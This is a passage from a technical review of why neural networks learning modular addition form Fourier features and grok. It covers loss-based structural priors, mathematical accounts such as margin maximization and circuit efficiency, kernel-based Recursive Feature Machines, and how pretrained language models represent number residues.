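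The choice of frequencies made little difference. The main runs used the five key frequencies of Nanda's trained network and averaged 720 epochs. Five randomly chosen sets gave averages of 760 to 880, a difference well within the variation between runs. This is expected, because multiplying every residue by the same nonzero number turns one frequency into another and preserves addition mod p. No frequency is therefore better than another for a network whose initialization favors none. Since the random sets also suit the task, they did not test the effect of wrong structure.

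Results on other operations are a better check. With the same Fourier features, the sphere design succeeded in all ten runs on multiplication but in only one on subtraction, even though waves in counting order are the right structure for subtraction and the wrong one for multiplication. This pattern suggests that the design's success depends on something other than these features, although there were no matching runs without them.

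For addition mod 59, none of the ten runs succeeded, and the best held-out accuracy averaged about 30 percent. That is roughly the share of held-out pairs for which the training set contained the same two numbers in reverse order, so these networks may have learned little more than that order doesn't matter. The sphere design was also unreliable in deep networks, with no successes at 10, 11, 12 or 16 layers.

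The same experiments show that Fourier power can mislead when used to compare designs. After 50,000 epochs, the sphere networks with Fourier features got every held-out pair right, but their five strongest frequencies accounted for 15.8 percent of the variance in their embeddings. In the ordinary networks, which averaged 37.5 percent accuracy, the figure was 48.8 percent.

### Supplying structure through the loss

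Researchers can also add a loss term that rewards a network for organizing its hidden states in a particular way. Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers on addition mod 97 with a term that pulls together the hidden states of training pairs in the same group and pushes different groups apart. Changing only the groups tests whether it matters which pairs are grouped together. *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026) added two more ways of grouping the pairs.

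| Pairs in the same group | Runs that generalized within 50,000 epochs |
|---|---|
| Same a + b mod 97 | 22 of 30 |
| Same a − b mod 97 | 14 of 15 |
| (a, b) and its mirror image (b, a) | 15 of 15 |
| a in the same band of ten, and b likewise | 1 of 15 |
| Random groups | 0 of 20 |

Groups based on a − b are wrong for addition, but a network can form them from the same waves in a and b that it uses to add. Bands of ten need different features. Howe concludes that a network can still generalize if the supplied structure is compatible with the features the general solution needs.

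However, all ten networks without the extra term also generalized. The random groups and the bands therefore show that unsuitable structure can block generalization, but not that a lack of structure causes the normal delay. The speedups are more relevant to that question. Grouping by a + b produced the fastest run, which took 2,000 epochs instead of 5,500 for the same seed. But even at the strongest setting, the median speedup was only 1.25, and two of the ten runs did not generalize in time.

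The extra term applies only to training pairs, which weakens this evidence against late formation. A network can group those pairs by memorizing their answers, so it may satisfy the term without forming any structure that works on held-out pairs.

The a + b term sped up generalization more when Howe applied it earlier. Applying it only during the first 2,000 epochs gave a median speedup of 2.7, and all ten runs generalized. Applying it from epoch 2,000 to 4,000 gave a speedup of 2.1. Early structure can therefore affect when a network generalizes, even long after the term that encouraged that structure is removed.

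Keeping the term on causes trouble partly because it makes the weights two to three times larger. When Howe prevented this by holding the total size of the weights constant, networks generalized a median of 8.6 times faster than the baseline. In the second paper, networks without the extra term were just as fast at the best weight size, so the speed there came from limiting the weights rather than from the supplied structure. At larger sizes, the a + b term kept the delay much shorter. At the smallest sizes, networks with the term stalled, while those without it generalized within hundreds of epochs.

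Truong (2026), in *Cross-Trajectory Chimera Interventions Reveal Dissociable Roles of Weight Magnitude and Direction*, found a smaller role for weight size than Howe did. Truong combined the overall size of one network's weights with the direction of another's, then continued training. The direction determined which solution the network approached, while size had only a modest effect on the delay. The results may differ because training can undo a single change in size, but not a limit applied at every step.

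### When a counting representation starts to matter

Removing the same kind of structure at several checkpoints can show when a network begins to depend on it. Chaudhari did this in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, using a small transformer that predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The network has to track the number of characters in the current line, and it learns to represent this count along a curve in a small subspace of its hidden states.

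Early in training, removing this subspace had no effect. As the curve formed, removing it increasingly raised the loss and made the network less likely to predict a line break. The curve emerged at about the same time as accurate predictions, so the finished representation did not go unused for long in this network. By contrast, the effect of intervening on the Collatz parity direction shrank during training, probably because other directions also contained parity.

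A pretrained model also depends on such a count. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) removed three directions that track the count in Llama-3.1-8B, which made its line breaks much less accurate. Removing three random directions had almost no effect. They then trained a small set of added weights to move the count closer to an ideal helix, without training on the correct line breaks. This reduced the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters.

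The same approach improved Llama's accuracy on questions such as which month comes four months after June. Llama represents the numbers in these questions partly as circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Training it only to make those circles more regular raised its accuracy from 36.3 to 73.3 percent, slightly above the 71.9 percent it reached when trained on the answers.

But when Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy rose only to 37.3 percent. Copying the 16 directions that differed most between the two models recovered most of the gain, so the training had improved accuracy largely through changes outside the circles it targeted.

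## Mathematical accounts of why Fourier features form

Networks that learn modular addition usually end up with sines and cosines in their weights, although nobody builds them in. Several theories explain why, and some also explain grokking, the delay before the network generalizes. Most of the proofs apply to networks with one hidden layer, not to transformers. Many also assume that the training set contains every pair of inputs, so there are no held-out pairs on which grokking could occur.

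### Symmetry under shifts

In the equation a + b = c (mod p), adding the same number to a and c gives another correct equation. For example, with p = 7, 3 + 5 = 1 becomes 4 + 5 = 2. If the training set contains every pair (a, b), this shift only reorders it.

Waves behave simply under shifts. With w_k = 2πk/p as before, shifting a wave by s gives

cos(w_k(n + s)) = cos(w_k n + w_k s)

The phase changes but the frequency does not, so shifts never mix one frequency with another.

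Suppose a hidden unit adds a weight u(a) for the first number to a weight v(b) for the second and squares the sum. It multiplies the result by a weight r(c) to get its contribution to the score of each answer c. While all the weights are small, the network gives every answer about the same probability, and gradient descent raises the right answer's score relative to the average score.

Squaring produces u(a)², v(b)² and 2u(a)v(b). The first two terms depend on only one of the numbers, which alone gives no information about the sum, so their effects cancel over the full set of pairs. If r averages to zero, what remains is the average over all pairs of

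2u(a)v(b)r(a + b)

If u, v and r are waves, this average is zero unless all three have the same frequency. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) uses this fact to write the unit's average contribution as a sum of separate terms, one per frequency. Early in training, the gradient for the frequency-k part of a weight vector therefore depends only on the frequency-k parts of the unit's other weights. This is only approximately true when the training set is incomplete.

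### Gromov's explicit solution

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down weights that solve the task with units of this kind. A unit with frequency k has the weights

u(a) = cos(w_k a + φ₁)

v(b) = cos(w_k b + φ₂)

r(c) = cos(w_k c + φ₃)

The phases φ₁ and φ₂ are random, and φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂. Squaring u(a) + v(b) gives several waves, including cos(w_k(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂). Multiplying that one by r(c) gives

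½cos(w_k(a + b − c)) + ½cos(w_k(a + b + c) + 2φ₃)

The phases cancel in the first term, so at the right answer it equals ½ for units of every frequency. At a wrong answer, its value differs between frequencies, as in Nanda's networks. With p = 7 and one unit for each of the three frequencies, the three cosines sum to 3 at the right answer and to −0.5 at every wrong one.

The second term and the other waves from the squaring still have random phases, so they mostly cancel across units. With N units, the first terms add up to N/2 at the right answer, while the rest typically total about √N. For 400 units, the first terms add up to 200 and the rest to about 20.

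The formula proves only that a solution exists, but Gromov found in experiments that training reaches it, at least approximately. Networks trained with plain gradient descent had periodic weights whose phases nearly satisfied φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃. They also needed fewer units than the formula does, because training can produce phases that cancel better than random ones.

These networks grokked without weight decay or other explicit regularization. To track the features during training, Gromov scaled each unit's Fourier spectrum so that the squares of its components added up to 1, then summed their fourth powers. This measure, the inverse participation ratio, is 1 for a single component and 1/m for m equally strong ones. In a run with the AdamW optimizer, its average rose slowly from the start of training and much faster around the time of grokking. Gromov suggests, but does not prove, that once the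 training loss is low enough, the network can improve further only by learning the right features.

### Frequencies compete inside each unit

A unit with random starting weights contains every frequency. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, explain how one of them comes to dominate. Their network uses the same input weights for a and b, so each frequency in a unit has four numbers: an input magnitude α and phase φ, and an output magnitude β and phase ψ. The misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far the phases are from Gromov's condition. For small weights and a training set of all pairs, each frequency follows

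dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D

dβ/dt = pα² cos D

dD/dt = −p(4β + α²/β) sin D

(The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

Under the third equation, D moves towards zero, and it moves faster when the magnitudes are large. Under the first two, the magnitudes grow fastest when D is near zero. If D starts beyond 90 degrees, the magnitudes shrink until D falls below 90 degrees. Large magnitudes and good alignment therefore reinforce each other, so a small early lead grows. The idealized network for sparse parity had the same kind of accelerating growth.

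Suppose two frequencies, A and B, in the same unit both start with β = 1, measured on some small scale, but A is misaligned by 30 degrees and B by 90. Setting α = √2·β at the start simplifies the arithmetic, and the equations preserve this ratio. Rescaling time to absorb the factor p then reduces them to dβ/dt = 2β² cos D and dD/dt = −6β sin D.

| Time | β of A | Misalignment of A | β of B | Misalignment of B |
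|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 30° | 1.0 | 90° |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 7° | 1.3 | 31° |
| 0.4 | 4.5 | 0.3° | 2.4 | 4° |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0° | 4.7 | 0.6° |

B aligns its phases almost completely, but by then A is much larger. A larger initial size can make up for poor alignment: if B started about 19 percent larger than A, the two would end up equal, and if it started any larger than that, B would end up ahead. The equations are accurate only while the weights are small, so the values near the end only show which frequency comes to dominate.

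He et al. prove that when all frequencies in a unit start with equal magnitudes, the one with the smallest misalignment very probably comes to dominate. The proof assumes that units square their input, starting weights are small and the training set is complete. It explains what form the features take and how quickly they emerge in that setting, but not the grokking delay.

Their experiments mostly use ReLU units, but the theory still seems relevant. When the team replaced ReLU in a trained network with x² or the absolute value, accuracy stayed at 100 percent. With x or x³ it fell to about 4 percent, which is chance for p = 23. The network therefore seems to depend on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, as squaring does. ReLU also produces components at multiples of the main frequency, but the team proves that the component at the r-th multiple is at most on the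 order of 1/r² as strong.

The race also helps explain why the whole network needs many units. Because the network uses the same weights for a and b, some unwanted waves also line up at the answers 2a and 2b, creating false peaks there. For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the false peaks are at 6 and 3, while the right answer is 1. He et al. prove that the false peaks are half as high as the true one when every frequency is equally represented and the phases are evenly spread. A large enough output scale then makes the network assign a high probability to the right answer.

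In their trained network for p = 23, the 512 units together covered all 11 frequencies. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained used only three to five of 56. Competition between frequencies within each unit can explain why that unit has one frequency, but not why a transformer leaves most frequencies unused.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), which also studies a two-layer network with squaring units, explains how frequencies emerge one after another. Training plateaus near one almost stationary state, then moves to the next as a new Fourier feature appears. The theory predicts that, for almost all starting weights, dormant units specialize to single frequencies before they grow, so it explains the form of the features as well as the sequence of plateaus. These plateaus do not require the network to have memorized its training set.

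### Weight decay and the three stages

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained their ReLU network with weight decay on three quarters of the pairs. They divide the run into three stages based on measurements, not a proof.

In the first stage, about 2,200 steps long, the network memorized its training pairs. All frequencies in a unit grew, but at different speeds, so a dominant one was already visible among the noise. Held-out accuracy reached about 70 percent only because the network gives the same output for (a, b) and (b, a). It failed on every held-out pair whose reverse was also held out.

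In the second stage, up to about step 10,000, the dominant frequencies kept growing while weight decay removed the others. The total size of the weights still increased, because larger scores continued to reduce the loss. Held-out loss fell sharply as each unit's spectrum became cleaner.

By the third stage, the training loss was so low that its gradient had almost vanished. Weight decay shrank the weights overall, and held-out accuracy rose slowly to 100 percent. This order differs somewhat from the three phases measured in Nanda's transformer, where most of the circuit formed before held-out performance improved.

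In this account, the useful frequency appears early in each unit but remains mixed with others, so the delay occurs because the representation is unfinished. However, the race equations do not include weight decay or missing pairs, and they cannot predict when each stage will end.

### Deriving the waves from the data

He and colleagues split the weights into waves before they analyze training, so their analysis doesn't explain how one would know to choose waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the waves from statistics of the training set.

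One account rewrites the early gradients in terms of "probability signatures", which are conditional probabilities in the data. The simplest is the probability of each answer given a. When the training set contains every pair (a, b), all answers are equally likely given a, so this signature contains no useful information. The first informative signature is the joint probability of b and the answer, given a. For addition mod 3 with a = 1, the possible combinations are b = 0 with answer 1, b = 1 with answer 2, and b = 2 with answer 0, each with probability 1/3.

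As a matrix, that signature is a shift by one, divided by 3. In general, the signature for a = x is a shift by x, divided by p. Shifts can be applied in any order with the same result, so their matrices share a set of eigenvectors, the patterns that each matrix only multiplies by a number. A pattern F that a shift by one multiplies by ω satisfies

F(n + 1) = ωF(n)

The pattern must return to its starting value after p steps, so ω^p = 1. The solutions are the complex waves e^{2πikn/p}, whose real and imaginary parts are cosines and sines. The Fourier basis therefore follows from this analysis without having to be assumed.

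In this basis, each frequency in a hidden unit has three complex amplitudes, U and V for the two inputs and W for the output. To leading order, with weight decay λ and a positive constant C,

dU/dt = C·W·V̄ − λU

where the bar means complex conjugate. The equations for V and W are similar, and none of them involves another frequency. If all three amplitudes have the same size z and their phases are aligned, they reduce to

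dz/dt = Cz² − λz

A frequency's amplitude z grows in proportion to z², while weight decay shrinks it in proportion to z. Weight decay therefore sets a threshold of λ/C in every unit, and a frequency grows only if its amplitude starts above it. With C = 1 and λ = 0.1, an amplitude of 0.12 grows and one of 0.08 fades.

Wang and colleagues analyse two-layer networks with small starting weights and a smooth activation function that has a quadratic component. They show that if some frequency passes the threshold, the first frequency to grow without limit in the approximate equations becomes dominant, and its phases approach Gromov's condition at the same time. For incomplete training sets and randomly mislabelled pairs, they show that the same wave-building term remains, with an added random error.

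Their experiments used 80 percent of the pairs for training and assigned random labels to a tenth of those. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training labels and got no held-out pairs right. With weight decay of λ = 0.0001, it reached almost 100 percent accuracy on the clean pairs, the mislabelled ones and the held-out ones. At 0.0005 it still generalized but no longer fit the random labels, and at 0.001 it failed to converge. Generalization therefore depended on weight decay here, although Gromov's networks, trained on clean labels, grokked without it.

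The same statistics may explain why memorization can progress faster at first. Early in training, the loss fell faster on mislabelled pairs than on clean ones. Among clean pairs with the same a, no answer occurs twice, but random labels repeat some answers by chance. These repeats create gradient terms proportional to the small weights, whereas the terms that build waves are proportional to products of two small weights and so start out weaker. This is a partial explanation of the timing, but Wang and colleagues do not derive the length of the plateau from it.

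Their method also applies to other operations, such as bitwise XOR. There, the corresponding shifts flip bits, and the shared patterns are the parities of subsets of the bits. The team reports that networks trained on XOR developed the predicted frequencies.

### Margin maximization

The margin of a network is the smallest gap, over all training examples, between the right answer's score and the highest score of any wrong answer. Larger weights widen every gap, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. Morwani and colleagues ask which network has the largest margin when the overall size of the weights is fixed.

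"Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization" proves a result for two-layer networks with squaring units, at least 4(p − 1) hidden units and a training set of all pairs. In every such network with the maximum margin, each active unit uses a single frequency, with phases that satisfy Gromov's condition, and every frequency occurs in at least one unit. Networks with weights spread over many frequencies can also get every pair right, but with smaller margins.

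A unit contributes more to the gap, on average, when it uses a single frequency. This average contribution depends on the product of the unit's three amplitudes at each frequency. If each of its three weight vectors has size 1 and uses only one frequency, the product is 1. If the unit splits each vector equally between two frequencies, every amplitude is about 0.71, so each product is about 0.35 and the two add up to only 0.71.

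The theorem measures the size of a network by cubing the length of each unit's weight vector and adding the results. A unit's output also grows as the cube of that length, so the network can divide its weights among many units without increasing its measured size for a given output, which lets it use every frequency. Ordinary weight decay adds the squares of the lengths instead. When Morwani and colleagues trained ReLU networks with it, the strongest frequency in a unit typically held about 90 percent of the power, so the units were nearly, but not exactly, single-frequency.

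With a very weak penalty on this measure of weight size, the network with the lowest loss has nearly the maximum margin. This links the theorem to training, but it does not show that gradient descent reaches that network or how long it takes. The theorem therefore explains what form the features take but not when they appear. He et al. partly fill this gap by showing that, while the weights are small, lowering the usual loss is nearly the same as raising the average margin.

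*Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) extends the theorem to sums of k numbers, for which the proof needs 2^{2k−2}(p − 1) hidden units. Li, Liang and colleagues also saw cosine patterns in the attention matrices of one-layer transformers, but their proof does not cover these patterns. The prediction that every frequency appears also fails for the transformers that keep only a few frequencies.

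### Circuit efficiency

Margin maximization compares networks at the end of training, whereas Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, ask why a network that already fits its training set would change its solution. They treat the network as a mixture of two circuits, one that memorizes and one that generalizes, and call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights.

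After the model has memorized the training data, larger scores still lower the loss, and weight decay favours whichever circuit produces them with smaller weights, as Nanda and colleagues had speculated. Grokking then requires three conditions: the general circuit works on held-out pairs and the memorizing circuit does not, the general circuit is more efficient, and the general circuit develops more slowly.

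The team checked these conditions in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables whose strengths were trained. When all three conditions held, held-out loss fell after a delay. When the general table was less efficient, it never took over. When both tables developed at the same speed, there was no delay.

The theory also predicts that memorization is the more efficient solution below some critical training-set size, because a memorizing circuit needs more weight for each additional pair and a general circuit does not. In one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113, Varma and colleagues confirmed that the weight needed for a given score grew with the number of pairs for memorization but stayed constant for the general solution.

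The theory predicts that a network that has generalized can lose this ability if it is trained further on too few examples. To test this, transformers were trained on all pairs until they generalized, then trained further on a small subset. When the subset was below a critical size, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to nearly zero. The critical size did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as the theory also predicts.

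Near the critical size, the two circuits can also end up evenly matched. Of 200 runs trained on 1,500 to 2,050 of the 12,769 pairs, at least six rose late to middling held-out accuracy and were still at that level when training ended. One of them settled at 83 percent.

The experiments are good evidence that efficiency affects which solution transformers trained with weight decay end up using. But the theory is about timing and doesn't explain why the efficient circuit consists of waves. It also assumes that this circuit develops slowly. Its main gap, which Varma and colleagues acknowledge, is that it doesn't explain grokking without weight decay. They suggest that gradient descent itself may favour efficient solutions, with weight decay adding to the effect. The lazy-to-rich account explains a delay through slow feature learning and does not need weight decay.

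### The effective theory of embeddings

An earlier theory links the delay to the geometry of the embeddings. *Towards Understanding Grokking* (Liu, Kitouni and colleagues, 2022) analyzes a small model that adds the embeddings of two numbers and passes the sum to a decoder. The main task was ordinary, non-modular addition.

Suppose the model has learned that 6 + 8 = 14, and let Eᵢ be the embedding of the number i. If E₅ + E₉ = E₆ + E₈, the decoder receives the same vector for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8 and must give the same answer, even if 5 + 9 was not in the training set. Four embeddings that satisfy such an equation form a parallelogram. If the training set contains enough pairs with equal sums, the equations force all the embeddings to be equally spaced along a line.

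Too few training pairs leave some embeddings undetermined. For the numbers 0 to 3, the pairs 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 place E₁ halfway between E₀ and E₂ but do not constrain E₃. Adding the pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 2 also fixes E₃. For the numbers 0 to 9, Liu and colleagues predicted that the spacing would usually be fully determined once the training set contained about 40 percent of the pairs, and their trained models changed behaviour near that point.

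To predict timing, they replaced the real training loss with a simpler one that averages

|E_i + E_j − E_m − E_n|²

over training pairs with equal sums, and divides by the total squared size of the embeddings. Deviations from equal spacing then shrink exponentially. The slowest rate, λ₃, sets the time needed to generalize, which is roughly proportional to 1/λ₃. More training pairs usually increase λ₃, so the theory predicts shorter delays with more data, as Power and colleagues had found.

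The proof covers only the claim that parallelograms must form when the decoder gets every training pair right and never gives two different inputs the same output. The simpler loss is an assumption, and the observed times only roughly match its predictions. For ordinary addition, the theory accounts for the form of the embeddings and their timing.

Liu and colleagues' theory does not carry over directly to modular addition. Equal steps in the same direction cannot lead back to the starting point after p steps unless every step is zero, which would make all the embeddings identical. In practice, the small model learned a circle, and its decoder treated different points in the same slice of the circle as equivalent. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theory would need a different measure of distance to cover this. They also saw structure emerge in a transformer's embeddings as the transformer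 generalized, but they did not derive that result from their equations.

### Grokking without a neural network

If learning features late can be enough to cause grokking, then grokking should also occur in other systems that learn features. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, found grokking in Recursive Feature Machines, which have no layers and do not use gradient descent.

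The method is built on a kernel machine, which predicts answers from the similarity between a new input and each training example. In one version, the similarity of inputs x and x′ is

(xᵀMx′)²

where each input marks the positions of a and b in a list of zeros and ones, and the matrix M determines which features count. At the start, M is the identity, so two pairs have a nonzero similarity only if they share a number in the same position.

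Each iteration fits the training set exactly. It then measures how strongly the predictions respond to changes in each input direction, averaged over the training examples, and uses the result to build a new M. With p = 61, held-out accuracy stayed near zero and held-out loss barely changed for about eight iterations. Accuracy then rose quickly to 100 percent. Training loss was zero throughout, so it could not be used to predict the jump.

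The matrix M changed gradually from the beginning. For addition, its blocks became circulant, meaning that each entry linking a value of a to a value of b depends only on their difference or sum mod p, which is another form of the shift symmetry. For multiplication, the same pattern appeared after Mallinar and colleagues reordered the nonzero numbers by exponent. When they supplied random circulant features in advance, an ordinary kernel machine learned the tasks easily, and neural networks learned them much faster.

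The team also proves that kernel machines with suitable circulant features carry out modular arithmetic through Fourier transforms. The proof explains why these features work, but it takes them as given and does not show how the iterations produce them. The evidence linking the features' gradual formation to the late jump is experimental.

Still, this experiment separates explanations for the delay that are hard to separate in a neural network. Each iteration fits a new predictor to the current features, so the delay cannot come from a readout that lags behind the features. It also cannot come from weight decay slowly removing a memorized solution, because the method does not use weight decay. For the first eight iterations, the features were not yet good enough for this kind of predictor to generalize.

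## Language models, and transformers trained on ordinary addition

A network trained on modular addition has to compute residues because the correct answer is a residue. Ordinary text and sums have no explicit modulus, yet language models learn number embeddings with strong repeating patterns, mainly at periods 2, 5 and 10. In some models, but not others, these patterns let a linear probe read a number's parity and last digit.

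### Fourier features in pretrained models

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how models use these patterns. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it got 99.74 percent of held-out sums right. For 15 + 93, some layers raised the scores of all numbers near 108, while others raised those of all even numbers or all numbers with the right last digit. Only 108 belonged to all three groups. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers produced errors of 10, 50 or 100, with the last digit still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers produced errors smaller than 6.

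The same network trained on these sums from random weights reached 94.44 percent accuracy. It had no Fourier spikes, and its errors were often off by one. The smaller GPT-2-small reached 53.95 percent from scratch, but 100 percent with all five seeds when it started with frozen pretrained embeddings and random weights everywhere else. The later layers could therefore learn to add once they had suitable embeddings. This suggests that useful representations form late or not at all when training from scratch, rather than that later layers are slow to learn to use them.

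Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the number representations of three larger models as a helix that combines a line for the number's size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. To test whether GPT-J used the helix, they ran the model on one sum and inserted the hidden state of a number from another. Inserting the real hidden state raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.34, and inserting only the fitted helix raised it by 7.21.

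### Spikes without readable residues

Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they examined. These included transformers from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, recurrent language models, and GloVe and FastText, two older methods that give each word a single vector. Counts of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text itself have the same spikes, probably because people write round numbers more often.

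To compare architectures, the team trained models with roughly 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. The tokenizer gives each integer from 0 to 999 its own token. The team reports Cohen's kappa (κ) as a percentage, so a perfect probe scores 100.

Linear probes on the transformer's embeddings reached a κ of 96 for n mod 2 and 85 for n mod 10. Probes on Gated DeltaNet, a modern recurrent design, reached 95 and 78. Probes on the LSTM stayed at chance for every modulus, although it had more Fourier power at period 10 than the transformer. The LSTM's residue classes overlapped, as the theorem on Fourier power and separability allows, and its best ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's.

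The LSTM's spectrum closely resembled that of the raw counts, so its embeddings may contain little about numbers beyond how common they are. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Adding residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output, raised κ to 85 for n mod 2 and 39 for n mod 10, so recurrence was not what had kept κ low.

The optimizer also affected the probe scores without changing the spikes. Probes on the transformer scored 85.4 for n mod 10 when it was trained with Muon, a newer optimizer, and 72.1 with AdamW. For Mamba-2, another recurrent design, scores were slightly higher with AdamW.

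### What the text contributes

Fu and colleagues then kept the transformer and optimizer fixed and removed different kinds of information from the training data.

| Change to the training data | What it removes | κ for n mod 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers visible together | links among larger groups of numbers | 77.2 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | distant context | 72.0 |
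| At most 2 numbers visible together | most links between numbers | 53.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | all but nearby context | 51.7 |
| Only 1 number visible at a time | all links between numbers | 45.0 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | all but one neighbouring token | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between documents | links between numbers and the surrounding words | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled at random | everything except how common each number is | chance |

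In the swapped text, every word stays in place, but the numbers come from a continuous run of numbers in other documents. A list such as 10, 20, 30 can therefore stay intact, but it may appear in a passage about something else. In the resampled text, each number is an independent random draw, so common numbers stay common but no longer tend to appear with particular words or other numbers.

The spikes were nearly identical in all these conditions, even with resampled numbers. The frequency of each number is therefore enough to produce spikes, but readable residues require information about where numbers occur. Links between numbers and surrounding words seem to matter most, since a model trained without two numbers appearing together still reaches 45.0. Links between numbers also help, because allowing up to eight numbers together closes most of the remaining gap.

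*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) describes a proof that embeddings become sinusoidal when the statistics linking items depend only on the distance between them. This condition is similar to the shift symmetry that produces waves in modular addition. Numbers in real text can meet it only approximately, since 100 occurs in many contexts where 101 doesn't.

### Which residues become readable

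For the transformer trained on the original text, κ was 96.1 for n mod 2, 85.4 for n mod 10, 63.5 for n mod 5 and 34.9 for n mod 4. It was near chance for n mod 3, 7 and 9, which can't be determined from the last digits of a decimal number.

The figure for n mod 5 understates what the embeddings contain. A κ of 85.4 for n mod 10 means the probe gets the last digit right 86.9 percent of the time. Since the last digit determines n mod 5, the same probe could give n mod 5 correctly at least as often, for a κ of at least about 84. The direct probe does worse because it needs a single linear score for each residue. For example, one score must be high both for numbers ending in 2 and for those ending in 7, and these may lie far apart in the embeddings. A probe can therefore fail to recover a coarse residue even when another probe can recover a finer one from the same embeddings.

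Larger pretrained models also learn some of the residues that are not obvious from a number's decimal digits. In all eight models that Fu and colleagues tested, κ was above 98 for n mod 2, 5 and 10. For n mod 3, it was below zero in GPT-2 but 99.8 in Llama-3-8B. Only DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, did well on n mod 7, with a κ of 84.4. Factors other than size also mattered, since Mamba-2.8B reached 99.4 for n mod 3 while the larger Falcon-Mamba-7B reached only 48.5.

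### Gradual growth during pretraining

In the transformer trained on ordinary text, Fourier power and probe accuracy for periods 2, 5 and 10 rose together smoothly from the start of training, without a plateau followed by a jump.

A model's ability to calculate can develop much later than its representation of numbers. *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) examined saved checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2-7B. It measured how well a linear readout could recover each number's position on a target shape such as a helix, and how well the model could count a given number of steps forward. The representation reached half its final quality after 4 to 21 billion training tokens, while the ability to count forward took 84 to 210 billion to reach half its final level.

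At least part of this delay in learning to add came from an early representation that was still too irregular, rather than from late use of a finished one. Hong and colleagues took the checkpoint at 9 billion tokens and fine-tuned it on 7,000 two-digit sums. When they added a loss term that pulled the numbers' hidden states towards a regular helix, the model reached 90 percent held-out accuracy after 1,400 steps, about five times sooner than without the term. Pulling them towards a helix with the numbers in shuffled positions did not help.

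They also used this method to test whether spikes are useful without readable residues. At three OLMo-2 checkpoints, the full helix raised addition accuracy by 10 to 30 percentage points. A loss term that only made residues and tens digits easier to separate raised it by 4 to 7 points. A target with the helix's Fourier spikes but no separable residues lowered it by 2 to 8 points. The noise added to make the residues inseparable may have caused some of this drop, but the spikes clearly did not offset it.

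Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two of their own models on six-digit and nine-digit sums. The model pretrained on the original text learned much faster than the one pretrained on resampled numbers, although both started with spikes. This is weaker evidence that readable residues help, because resampling also removes most other information about what numbers mean.

### Addition with one token or several

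Transformers trained only on addition cannot learn residues from the way people write about numbers. Whether they learn residues at all seems to depend heavily on how the answer is split into tokens.

Fu and colleagues trained transformers of the same size on sums of numbers with up to nine digits, split into tokens of up to three digits. For 123,456 + 700,700, the last two input tokens of the numbers add up to 1,156, so the last output token is 156 and 1 carries over. The token before it is 123 + 700 + 1 = 824, and the answer is 824,156. Each output token is therefore the sum of the matching input tokens and any carry, mod 1000. Since 1000 is a multiple of 2, 5 and 10, dropping the thousand doesn't change the sum mod 2, 5 or 10. With both optimizers, the networks developed sharp spikes, and probes for n mod 2, 5 and 10 were nearly perfect.

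They also trained networks on sums of at most 999, where every number and every answer is a single token. Here the spectrum changed with the seed and the optimizer, and the probes stayed near chance. A network doesn't have to use parity for these sums, though parity would still be useful. Because no sum exceeds 999, a network could place the numbers around a circle with either 1,000 or 1,111 positions and get the same answers. With AdamW, the network trained from one of two seeds grokked without developing readable decimal residues in its embeddings, so a parity probe would have missed whatever structure it used to generalize.

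Networks that read each number as a single token may learn the approximate size of a sum more easily than its last digit. The networks that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition from scratch used only low-frequency waves, which explains why they were often off by one. *Context Staircase* (2026) reports that, on an addition task, number embeddings matched low frequencies first and higher ones later. Parity has the highest possible frequency, so it would be one of the last features to form in this order.

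The comparison between one token and several calls for caution for two reasons. First, the networks use the same table of vectors to read tokens and to score answers, so learning to score answers directly shapes the embeddings. In a network with separate tables, modular structure could form elsewhere. Second, the nine-digit and three-digit tasks differ in more than tokenization. The team therefore also trained networks on six-digit sums with two tokenizers. Residues became readable when numbers were split into three-digit tokens, but not when most numbers were single tokens. Even this comparison is confounded, because a vocabulary of six-digit numbers is far larger and each token appears much less often.

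### Output tokens determine which digits form

A cleaner test changes the input and output tokens separately. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* trained four kinds of small transformer on three-digit sums. The two inputs were either single tokens or strings of digits, and the answer could take either form. Digit strings were reversed, so the network could write the units digit first, and each carry depended only on digits in positions it had already handled.

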